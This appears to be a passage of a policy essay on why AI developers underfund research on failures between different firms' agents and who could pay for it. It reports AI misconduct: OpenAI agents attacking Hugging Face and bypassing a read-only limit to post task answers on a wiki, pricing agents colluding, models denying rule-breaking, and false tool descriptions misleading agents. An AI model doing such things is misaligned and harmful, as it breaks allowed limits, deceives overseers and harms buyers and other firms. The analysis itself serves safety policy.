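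This was a within-firm failure, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI investigated, published its findings and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A US senator also opened an inquiry into the company, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause, but the attack harmed another company, and public blame made OpenAI bear some of the consequences.

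A less serious incident in June was almost as easy to trace. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they made some 18,000 posts and shared answers to their task. The researchers who discovered the posts could trace them because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Clark, the activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and the company has since said it is working out when and how to disclose such incidents.

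Tracing the cause would have been much harder if the agents had come from several developers. If the market shares had matched the four-developer example and agents had sent private messages at random, even the largest developer would have had records for both the sender and the recipient of only 16% of the messages. Each developer could have argued that another's agents started the attack, and each could have paused only its own agents.

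In other cases, the agents responsible may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Reid and colleagues describe how colluding agents could influence the reputation scores and lists of tools that newer agents rely on. The newer agents would treat the result as normal, so the collusion could continue after the agents that started it had gone.

The flash crash of 2010 had no single culprit either, and it still drew a large response, but regulators and exchanges led it. The crash was also sudden and visible on every trader's screen, whereas high prices or shared mistakes in reading medical records would not be.

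A cross-developer failure on that scale could hurt all developers by scaring customers away from AI agents in general. But the industry's reputation is itself a public good, so each developer could leave the others to protect it. The response to the Hugging Face attack is therefore good evidence that blame can prompt a developer to act, but only weak evidence that a failure that can't be traced to anyone would do the same.

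### Safety cases and legal duties

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could write one that covers other firms' agents, but would have to make assumptions about those agents. For instance, the developer might show that its own agent rejects nine out of ten false claims in tests. The number of false claims the agent accepts in use would still depend on how many other agents send and how convincing those claims are. A rival can change both by updating its model, which would make the safety case out of date even though the developer's own system hadn't changed.

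European rules mention interaction between AI systems. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, the EU's AI Act already required safety evaluations of general-purpose models, but the details were still undecided. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model a source of systemic risk. This is some evidence against Delaney and colleagues' expectation that such rules would be hard to write. But a developer could examine these tendencies with copies of its own model, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done.

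California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model contributed materially. If two developers' models caused a disaster together, the law could cover both developers, but each might argue that only the other's model contributed materially. Collusion that raises prices slightly in many shops would not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

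Stricter rules would not necessarily produce good research. Delaney and colleagues note that developers have reason to design safety evaluations that their models will pass. They can also do this in a test of interaction by choosing the other participants. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek sellers colluded far more alongside Gemini sellers than among copies of themselves, so a developer in DeepSeek's position could get a much better result by leaving Gemini out. To get a meaningful answer, a regulator would have to specify which other models take part.

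Legal liability can even discourage research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that knows how its product might be unsafe is more likely to be found negligent if something goes wrong. They make this point about experiments with deliberately misaligned models, but it applies equally to a developer that discovers its agents collude with a rival's. If nobody has tested for collusion, each developer can say it didn't know.

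### Measures of neglect

Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues between December 2024 and March 2025 considered multi-agent research promising. They rated 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how far solving the area would reduce the risk of severe harm, and for tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by the product of the two average scores. Multi-agent metrics and evaluations came 7th, multi-agent security came 8th, and every multi-agent topic in the survey was among the top 30.

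These positions are fragile because only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and the two topics received six or seven ratings each. If one person had rated the tractability of multi-agent evaluations one point lower, the topic would have dropped from 7th to 10th. Specialists rated areas they knew well, so some may have favoured their own field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was behind both this survey and the 2024 count, so the two are not fully independent.

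A high ranking also doesn't show that an area is neglected, because the survey didn't ask how much research was already under way. O'Brien and colleagues do recommend that funders pay for places to test several agents together, one of a few areas they consider underfunded relative to the risk. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues found little research on detecting collusion between AI systems in complex settings, and even less on preventing it.

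Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer a more recent count in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025 from AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that often work separately. Only 163 dealt substantially with both fields' concerns. Six of those 163 addressed the idea that AI systems can each be safe alone but unsafe together, a theme that covers collusion, coordination failures and correlated failures. It was the rarest of the 15 themes they identified.

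The figure is therefore six out of 163, or just under 4%, not six out of 3,555. Many papers that stay within AI safety may be about groups of agents, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name multi-agent collusion as a concern found mostly in that field. They also used a language model to sort the 163 papers into themes and didn't check its choices against independent human judgement. They divide papers by field, not by employer, so their count can't show whether developers now publish more on multi-agent safety than they did in 2024. The count does suggest that researchers who study harm to the public, such as discrimination by automated decisions, rarely work on these failures with those who study how AI systems behave.

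## Whether developers could do the research together

If developers together gain more from a research project than it costs, they could split the cost. The four in the earlier example could have come out $5 million ahead this way. According to the fourth premise, real developers can't easily do this. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to studying failures between different developers' systems than competition law, the subject of much of the recent debate about cooperation on safety.

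### What a developer can learn without a rival's help

A developer can pay to use a rival's public model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model. It can't buy the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), unreleased versions, or records of what customers' agents have done. How much these limits matter depends on the kind of failure.

Correlated failures are the easiest to study with ordinary access, because a developer can find the errors its systems share with its rivals' systems on its own. It needs the rivals' help only to trace the cause.

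Anyone with ordinary access to two public models can test whether they can collude to keep prices high, as Lee's experiment did. But the test doesn't show how often shops' agents collude in practice, which depends on instructions that the rival developer's customers write.

A developer can measure how often a rival's model accepts a false claim. But how far an error spreads from agent to agent in a cascade also depends on how many other agents each one deals with, and only the companies that run the agents have records of that.

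Ordinary access also comes late, since a developer can test a rival's model only once customers are using it. The rival can also withdraw that access. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding assistant Cursor, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought. According to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*, OpenAI cited a lack of trust after alleged breaches of contract by Musk's companies.

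Terms of service are another limit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted the use of their models' output to develop competing models. These terms allow a test like Lee's, but they might stop a developer from training its own agents on what a rival's agents write, which is the most direct way to fix a weakness found in the test.

### Trade secrets and liability

A developer that gives a rival deeper access to its model has to reveal where the model fails. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the commercial cost is immediate, while the safety benefit is spread widely. A tester could also collect the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation.

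Liability also deters companies. A company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger can no longer say it didn't know. Delaney and colleagues raised the same worry about a company's own research. Ehsan argues that whichever company joins a testing scheme first creates a written record that the others avoid. This is less of a problem when two developers test their agents together, because both receive the same warning. Developers outside the scheme can still claim ignorance, however.

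Companies can sometimes learn from each other's data without seeing it. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. AI developers could similarly send their agents to a neutral host, which would tell each developer how often its agent misled others or was misled, without revealing the other agents' instructions. This would protect most secrets, though a developer might still learn something about its rivals from how their agents behave.

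### Competition law

American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and AI companies that talked about slowing down have already been sued under it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to develop its most capable models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers sued all four companies, claiming that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As of 3 October, the case was at an early stage and no court had certified the subscribers' proposed class (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

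The lawsuit is about how fast companies improve their products. An agreement to test two agents together doesn't limit what either company sells, so it should be much easier to defend. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

Officials have mostly sided with Altman on this point. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter,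 a former head of the division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable review doesn't stop private parties, such as the four subscribers, from suing. Developers can also register a joint project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages they would face in a lawsuit. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that laws of this kind give only partial protection to agreements on the pace of development, but joint testing is closer to the research that the act was written for.

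A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity is a useful guide to what developers can share. In it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats were unlikely to break competition law. They distinguished these technical details from information about prices, costs, customers and business plans. A report that false claims are spreading between agents resembles the threat warnings the statement covered.

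Records of shops' pricing agents are riskier to share because they consist largely of prices and plans. The case against RealPage rested on competitors pooling this kind of data. Developers that agreed on how their agents should respond to rivals' prices might themselves be accused of price-fixing. They could avoid most of the risk by testing agents in simulated shops, but then they wouldn't learn how often real agents collude. Competition law is therefore a more serious obstacle to joint research on collusion than to joint research on cascades or correlated failures.

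Smaller developers worry that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to set the rules for everyone else, an argument made by Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. A testing scheme could have this effect if its members certified each other's agents, and customers then avoided agents without certification. Letting any developer enter its agents on the same terms would answer much of this objection.

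The legal question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordination on releasing new capabilities needed special protection. But the debate is mainly about slowing down, and it isn't evidence that developers can't legally test their agents together.

### The cost of organising it

Joint research takes a lot of organising even when nobody objects to it. If each pair of developers needs its own agreement to exchange secrets, four developers need six agreements and ten need 45. A shared test site would need only one contract per developer, but someone would have to set it up and run it.

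Testing pairs of models is also not enough. Gemini and Claude colluded strongly when they were the only models in a market, but collusion nearly disappeared in Lee's market with one seller from each of four developers. Four models can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten models can form 1,013. Nobody could test them all under many different instructions, so the developers would have to agree on which combinations matter.

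The developers would have to keep paying after the first study because new models would also need testing. If each of four developers released four models a year, there would be 16 releases, each needing a test with each of the other three developers' models. Updating the pairwise results alone would therefore take 48 tests a year. These costs could break up a coalition. The smallest developer in the earlier example gained only $500,000 from sharing the cost of the project, so legal and security expenses above that amount would give it a reason to leave.

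### Who can act when agents meet

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined which organisations can prevent failures between agents. This depends on who governs the agents.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Help-desk agents that sort and resolve a company's IT requests | The organisation, across the whole system |
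| Several organisations under agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace or the members jointly for what happens between them |
| No central authority | An agent that finds and uses tools on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, with everything else depending on voluntary cooperation or public action |

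When one organisation governs all the agents, it can set their permissions and test the whole system. For example, it can corrupt one agent's output and check whether the others catch the error. A bank that buys agents from three developers can do this without asking the developers to cooperate with each other, so it can find some failures between their agents itself. But it has little reason to publish the results, and it can't retrain the models.

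Organisations that agree on shared rules can do things together that none of them could do alone. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both countries follow a shared framework. The rules for agents could require every member to take part in joint tests, report incidents and keep signed records of what its agents did. A marketplace could also watch for sellers' prices rising together and suspend the agents responsible.

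Some of these rules must be compulsory for all members. Collusion is profitable, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared agreement require safeguards against it. They also argue for enforcing limits on shared resources, because an organisation that restrains its own agents soon loses out to others that don't. A group of developers could draw up such rules for a test site, but in a market the deployers or the marketplace operator would have to adopt them.

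If no shared test site exists, an organisation can build stand-ins for the other agents, such as copies of its own. Reid and colleagues consider this less informative, because the result depends heavily on what the organisation assumes about the agents it is imitating. The published experiments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same limitation.

On the open internet, an organisation can't count on the agents it meets to follow any rules. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile. It can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, or give the agent more freedom and adopt voluntary standards that help agents recognise others that have adopted them. Both options protect the organisation's own agent better than they protect everyone else.

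### Incidents and cascades that nobody can manage alone

Reid and colleagues identify several gaps that they think neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. One is the lack of shared knowledge about incidents. Public databases record only failures that are publicly known, and companies have reason to keep quiet about those they catch internally, which are often the most useful to learn from.

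Secrecy is particularly harmful when a failure involves several companies' systems. Suppose a corrupted tool sends hidden instructions to agents at dozens of companies. Each company may notice only a strange request that looks like a minor fault in its own system, and they can see the pattern only by comparing records. But a developer that reports what happened may also expose a rival's weakness, which gives the rival a reason to object. A neutral body could remove names before passing reports on, although a distinctive failure might still reveal whose agent was involved.

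Companies also lack a way to stop a cascade that runs through several companies' services. In the flash crash of 2010, a safeguard at one exchange could pause trading in the futures that investors were selling. A cascade among AI agents might run through tool registries, identity services and marketplaces with different owners. If one registry withdrew a corrupted tool, copies elsewhere could keep working.

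Exchanges and cybersecurity teams already use most of the methods needed to stop a cascade of failures between AI systems. According to Reid and colleagues, service operators lack legal cover for acting together and a forum in which to coordinate. It is also unclear whether an operator that shut down a service to stop a cascade would be protected from claims over the interruption. Developers could pay for research on when to halt agents, but they would need the operators to put the findings into practice.

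### What developers have tried

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found, which any other developer could read for free. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. These findings describe each company's models separately, not how the two companies' models behave together.

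The two companies later held talks on a legally binding agreement to look for hidden risks in each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (21 September 2026). The talks took place earlier that year, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, and neither company would comment on them. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and that neither would have kept the other's data.

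It is unclear whether the companies completed the agreement. The Information's source did not know whether they had done so before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Mint describes the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan writes that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but he relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so his account is weak evidence.

Both companies already sell API access to their commercial models, so the contract would mainly have added permission to probe them and rules for doing so. That would have been enough to put Claude and GPT agents in the same simulated market. However, the reports describe a search for weaknesses in each company's models and don't mention running the models together. A ban on keeping data might also have made it harder to study the results later or share them with outsiders.

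OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks but gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to give independent evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's. The pledges are about oversight of each company separately, but an evaluator who worked inside both could compare records that neither would show the other, if the confidentiality terms allowed it.

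The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded in 2023, has the closest thing to a shared research budget. That year it announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, funded by its members and philanthropists. The fund is good evidence that competitors can pool money for safety, and developers outside the forum can use any published results for free. But paying for research is easier than giving rivals access to unreleased models or customer records, and a fund can award grants to study one model at a time without any member giving such access.

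### Shared standards for agents

Developers cooperate more readily on standards, because each one's agents become more useful when they can work with other companies' products. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools. Other developers can use it for free, and Anthropic benefits when they do because more tools become available to its own agents.

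A common format doesn't ensure that agents understand each other. Two companies' agents may both use a field called "deadline" but mean different things by it, without either noticing. Standards can also help errors spread. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which false tool descriptions on MCP servers were highly effective at misleading agents. They also report that the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A mistake by one developer's coding agent could therefore reach many other developers' agents through a shared tool. Developers would have to test agents and tools together to find such failures, and adopting the standard doesn't require them to do so.

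Identity standards for agents would make failures easier to trace. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but have no incentive to do so for agents they don't control. Many agents that people run themselves therefore have no verifiable identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but developers may adopt different ones, and no widely trusted body exists to issue the credentials.

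Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which made secure website connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates. They suggest a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents. But Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that relies on corporate sponsors and donations. Its success suggests a voluntary coalition might close this particular gap, even though most beneficiaries would never pay.

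## Who should pay for the research

The fifth premise is that some outside party can pay for research on cross-developer failures and ensure it is done well. Several could, but each has a weakness. Philanthropies can choose projects for the public's benefit but can't make developers open their systems. Governments can, and a compulsory levy on developers would give them steady funding. Insurers have a good commercial reason to study correlated failures but little reason to study collusion. The clearest test so far is a $10 million call for proposals from 2026, which has a developer among its sponsors.

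The funder should represent the people who benefit from the research, or it will spend too little. It needs access to the AI systems and to records of how customers use them. It should also be independent of the firms it studies, because some findings will embarrass them.

| Who pays | Benefits it has reason to count | Access to systems | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | All of them, if they aim to serve the public | Public models, unless developers agree to more | Good, if the money doesn't come from developers |
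| One national government | Those within its borders | Can compel firms under its jurisdiction | Good, but it may favour its own country's firms |
| Governments acting together | Most of them | Wider, if members pool their legal powers | Good, with less reason to favour one country's firms |
| Developers, through a levy | Few, but they have to pay anyway | Good, if the law behind the levy requires it | Good only if someone else picks the projects |
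| Deployers, marketplaces and insurers | Their own losses | Records of agents in use, but not unreleased models | Good, unless they also develop models |

### The $10 million call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, five organisations announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of groups of AI agents. They were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities:

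- sandboxes and testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated workflows that cross several organisations;
- the science of agent networks, including how abilities emerge in a group and how networks fail or become volatile;
- agent infrastructure, which means stress-testing the protocols agents use for identity, reputation and commitments;
- oversight and control, which means monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they do collectively.

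These priorities cover collusion and cascades well, but none of the four descriptions mentions correlated failures, which support the case for outside funding at least as well as cascades do.

Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious work, and projects can last one or two years. The full sum would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. The project in the four-developer example cost $15 million, more than the entire call, so grants of this size suit experiments and prototypes better than a permanent test site that keeps up with new models. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones.

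For-profit companies can't lead a project, but they can join one led by a university or non-profit. This stops developers from collecting grants for their own product research but still lets them contribute data or engineers.

One selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", is close to the argument of the five premises. Applicants must identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve their problem. A study of collusion between sellers' agents should meet this criterion, but a study of how one company's help-desk agents get in each other's way should not, because the company has good reason to pay for it. The criterion is hard to apply because every applicant has reason to claim a market failure, and most reviewers can't see what developers already plan to study. Having a developer among the sponsors helps somewhat, because Google DeepMind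 knows its own plans.

The call also doesn't require projects to involve more than one developer. It covers agents that act for different parties, but those parties might all use Gemini. A team could follow the rules and still repeat the main limitation of the developers' own experiments. The sponsors could avoid this by asking every experimental project to include models from at least two developers, which would add little to the cost of a study like Lee's.

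The sponsors expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026. They do not appear to have announced any awards by November, so it is too early to judge how strictly they applied the criterion.

### What Google DeepMind's part shows

When a developer helps pay for public research, this seems to contradict the claim that developers won't pay. The developer might be acting out of goodwill or self-interest, or it might be paying part of a cost it would not pay in full.

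Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on the safety of highly capable AI, gave some of the company's reasons in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start* (Heaven, 2026). He said that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" and that the company would like there to be one. He thinks academics can look further ahead and do work that isn't a priority in industry laboratories. He comes close to admitting that the laboratories leave this research undone.

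Self-interest could also explain Google's funding. The company had made tools for building agents a centrepiece of its developer conference the month before. It will need people who understand how agents behave in groups, and a new academic field would train them. Sponsoring the field also lets Google influence which questions researchers ask first.

Cost-sharing explains why the company looked for partners. In the four-developer example, the largest developer wouldn't fund the project alone but would contribute $5 million if others supplied the remaining $10 million. Google DeepMind's statement that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with goodwill. The announced $10 million is too small to settle the matter. Heaven notes that it is far less than the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams. The announcement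 doesn't break the sum down by sponsor, but if all five had paid equally, each would have given $2 million.

The company's next actions will be better evidence of its motives. If its partners stopped paying, a firm that was only sharing costs would stop too, while one with a strong private interest would carry on alone but probably keep some of the results private. Opening records of how customers' agents behave would be harder than giving money, and would do more to show that the company wants to find out what goes wrong.

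OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the sponsors, but they will be able to use whatever the researchers publish. Both have put money into a different fund for AI safety, so they are not free riding on everything. Developers seem willing to contribute modest sums to public research, which is more than we would expect from the simplest version of the second premise.

All the sponsors consider the applications, and whichever one funds a project may attach its own conditions. A researcher who wants to show that Gemini agents collude with a rival company's agents might therefore need money from a sponsor that develops Gemini. The sponsors could make such research more independent by letting ARIA or Schmidt Sciences decide on and pay for any project that tests a Google product. Some people would still doubt Schmidt Sciences' independence because its founder worked at Google, although that is no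 evidence that it would favour the company.

### Other grants

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had more than £27 million available by 20 February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The money is for alignment in general, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. A pricing agent that keeps prices high may be doing what its owner intends, so much of this research will not help with collusion. Some projects may be relevant, since the fund also supports economics and game theory.

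The Alignment Project separates its donors from grant selection more than the multi-agent call does. The AI Security Institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said that its money does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert guidance. A fund for cross-developer research could copy this arrangement and also give grantees access to several developers' systems at once, which is what they need most.

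ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, is closer to the subject. It is meant to produce infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts with each other without an intermediary. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it as open for funding. In Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), the programme's director discussed what happens when agents don't share interests. Secure contracts would make many transactions safer, but they could also help cartels. In the vending-machine test, a binding contract could have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting the minimum price it had proposed. A programme that builds such tools should also pay someone to study how sellers could abuse them.

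The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students on a much smaller scale. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. It does not cover tuition or living costs in this round, so fellows need other funding for those. Even a hundred fellows would cost $760,000 a year in these two budgets, which makes the programme a cheap way to draw students into the field.

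These amounts can't be added up to a meaningful total. Most of the Alignment Project's money goes to other questions, the AI Safety Fund covers AI safety in general, and some organisations back several of the funds. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names Schmidt Sciences and ARIA among the Alignment Project's backers, and both also sponsor the multi-agent call. Of these sums, only the call's $10 million is clearly for research on groups of agents. Spread over two years, it comes to $5 million a year.

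### How serious experts think the risk is

Whether $5 million a year is too little depends partly on how much harm the research could prevent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

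One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses among interacting systems. The experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even if companies and governments made practical efforts to prevent it. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that experts rated most severe. They were also not among the five chosen most often when each expert named up to three main concerns, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose them.

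Even the lowest figure, if accurate, would justify a great deal of research. Making a $100 billion loss just 0.01 percentage points less likely would be worth $10 million. But the experts' probabilities are weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues point out that the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. If the true probability were 0.05%, a hundredth of the lowest figure, the research would have to remove a fifth of the risk to pay for itself by preventing catastrophes alone. It might still be worthwhile if it also reduced ordinary harms such as high prices.

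The estimate also covers disasters caused by one company's own agents, and nobody asked the panel to separate these from cross-developer failures. One expert thought multi-agent systems were more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own, and that transparency and proper controls on each system would deal with many of the problems. If that is right, general safety research would address much of the risk, and a separate budget would be harder to justify. The expert's view seems more plausible for coordinated cyberattacks than for collusion, which can harm buyers even when every agent is under its owner's control.

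On most of the 24 risks, the panel held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable. Experts agreed less about companies that provide computing power and data. One expert wanted these companies to take much of the responsibility for multi-agent risks, because agents reach their tools over networks that the companies run and could secure. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of disagreement mainly moral, since more data won't settle who in a chain of suppliers should be liable.

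Responsibility in this study combined who should take the lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. None of these is the same as who should pay for research. For example, developers might have a duty to the public to make agents safer, while a government funds the study that shows what "safer" means. Still, the answers give some support to a levy, because they place responsibility on both the firms that cause the risk and the authorities that could collect the money.

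### Governments and national free riding

A government that pays for published research also helps foreigners, so each government has reason to leave the spending to others. How serious this is depends on the size of the country and of the project.

Suppose the project's $100 million in benefits are spread across the world in proportion to economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would gain $25 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid the full $15 million cost. The European Union produces about a sixth and would gain roughly $17 million, slightly more than the cost. No single EU member would gain nearly as much, so the members would have to fund the project together. The United Kingdom would gain about $3 million, so on this reasoning it should wait for someone else to pay.

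The British government has been one of the most active funders. It contributes to the multi-agent call through ARIA and runs the Alignment Project, which also has Canadian and Australian backers. No American government agency is a named sponsor of either fund. The expectation that countries will free ride on each other therefore doesn't predict well who pays first, perhaps because governments also hope to attract researchers and influence how other countries regulate AI.

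It may better predict how much they pay. In the earlier model of a research budget, where $100 million is the best amount for everyone together, the United States would stop at $6.25 million if it counted only its own quarter of the benefit. The European Union would then add nothing, because its own preferred total is only about $2.8 million. If the two decided together and counted both their shares, they would spend about $17 million, which is nearly three times what the United States would spend alone but still far below $100 million.

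Cooperation between governments is easier for research than for regulation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's summary, gives the example of a country that regulates dangerous AI but remains at risk because other countries don't. If one country pays for a study and publishes it, however, every country can read it, even if the others contribute nothing. Acting on the findings is harder, because safeguards may have to be adopted wherever the agents run.

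Governments' main advantage is access to models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. An authority with access to two developers' models could run them together without showing either developer the other's secrets. However, these powers are for enforcement, and a study of ordinary collusion among shops might not qualify. A government also can't easily compel a foreign firm that doesn't sell in its market to provide access, although anyone can download and test open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

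A fair objection to public funding is that governments are slow. The UK announced the Alignment Project in summer 2025 and the first grants about half a year later. The multi-agent call was also slow, even with private sponsors. Shah told Heaven in June that within months there might be enough agents to be a real concern, but the projects he is helping to fund won't finish until 2027 at the earliest. A developer that releases four models a year would release eight during a two-year project. Results about particular models will be old by the time they appear, so public money is better spent on methods and test environments that researchers can reuse with each new release.

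Governments can also choose badly, by funding fashionable topics, protecting national champions or dropping a programme after an election. The Alignment Project relies on an expert advisory board whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which reduces the risk of poor choices but does not remove it. Having several independent funders helps more, because one may support a question that another overlooks. This may duplicate some work, but that is reasonable while nobody knows which lines of research will succeed.

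### A levy on developers, and two precedents

A levy would make developers contribute whether or not they benefit. If it raised $15 million in proportion to market share, the four developers in the example would pay $6 million, $4.5 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. If developers bore 20% of the harm, each would save more than it paid, and the levy would fund research they couldn't easily arrange to fund among themselves. If they bore only 10%, all four would lose money, so they would pay only if the levy were compulsory.

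An industry with $100 billion in annual revenue could raise $10 million through a levy of only 0.01%. A revenue levy would miss developers that give their models away, so a government might instead charge the cloud companies that run those models. The government could also exempt small developers. If the developer with 10% of the market paid nothing, the other three would pay about $6.7 million, $5 million and $3.3 million, and each would still gain when developers bear 20% of the harm.

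American electricity companies, for example, paid for joint research without a compulsory levy. In 1965, a failure spread across connected power networks and left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without electricity. Senators later proposed a federal research agency financed by a tax on electricity. The utilities responded by founding the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972. Members contributed according to their size, and state regulators generally let them recover the cost through customers' bills.

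The threat of a tax helped the utilities to overcome their free-rider problem, and a credible threat of a levy might do the same for AI developers. But unlike AI developers, most of the utilities were local monopolies, so they lost nothing when another utility used the results and could pass the cost on without losing customers. When American states prepared to open electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, utilities became less willing to pay for research that future rivals could use. The institute's income fell, and it began to let members choose which programmes to support. AI developers already compete with one another, so a voluntary institute for them would face this problem from the start.

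A blackout also hurts a utility's own customers, whereas collusion between AI agents benefits the sellers who pay for them. An institute that depended on developers for its income might therefore do good work on cascading failures but avoid studying how agents set prices.

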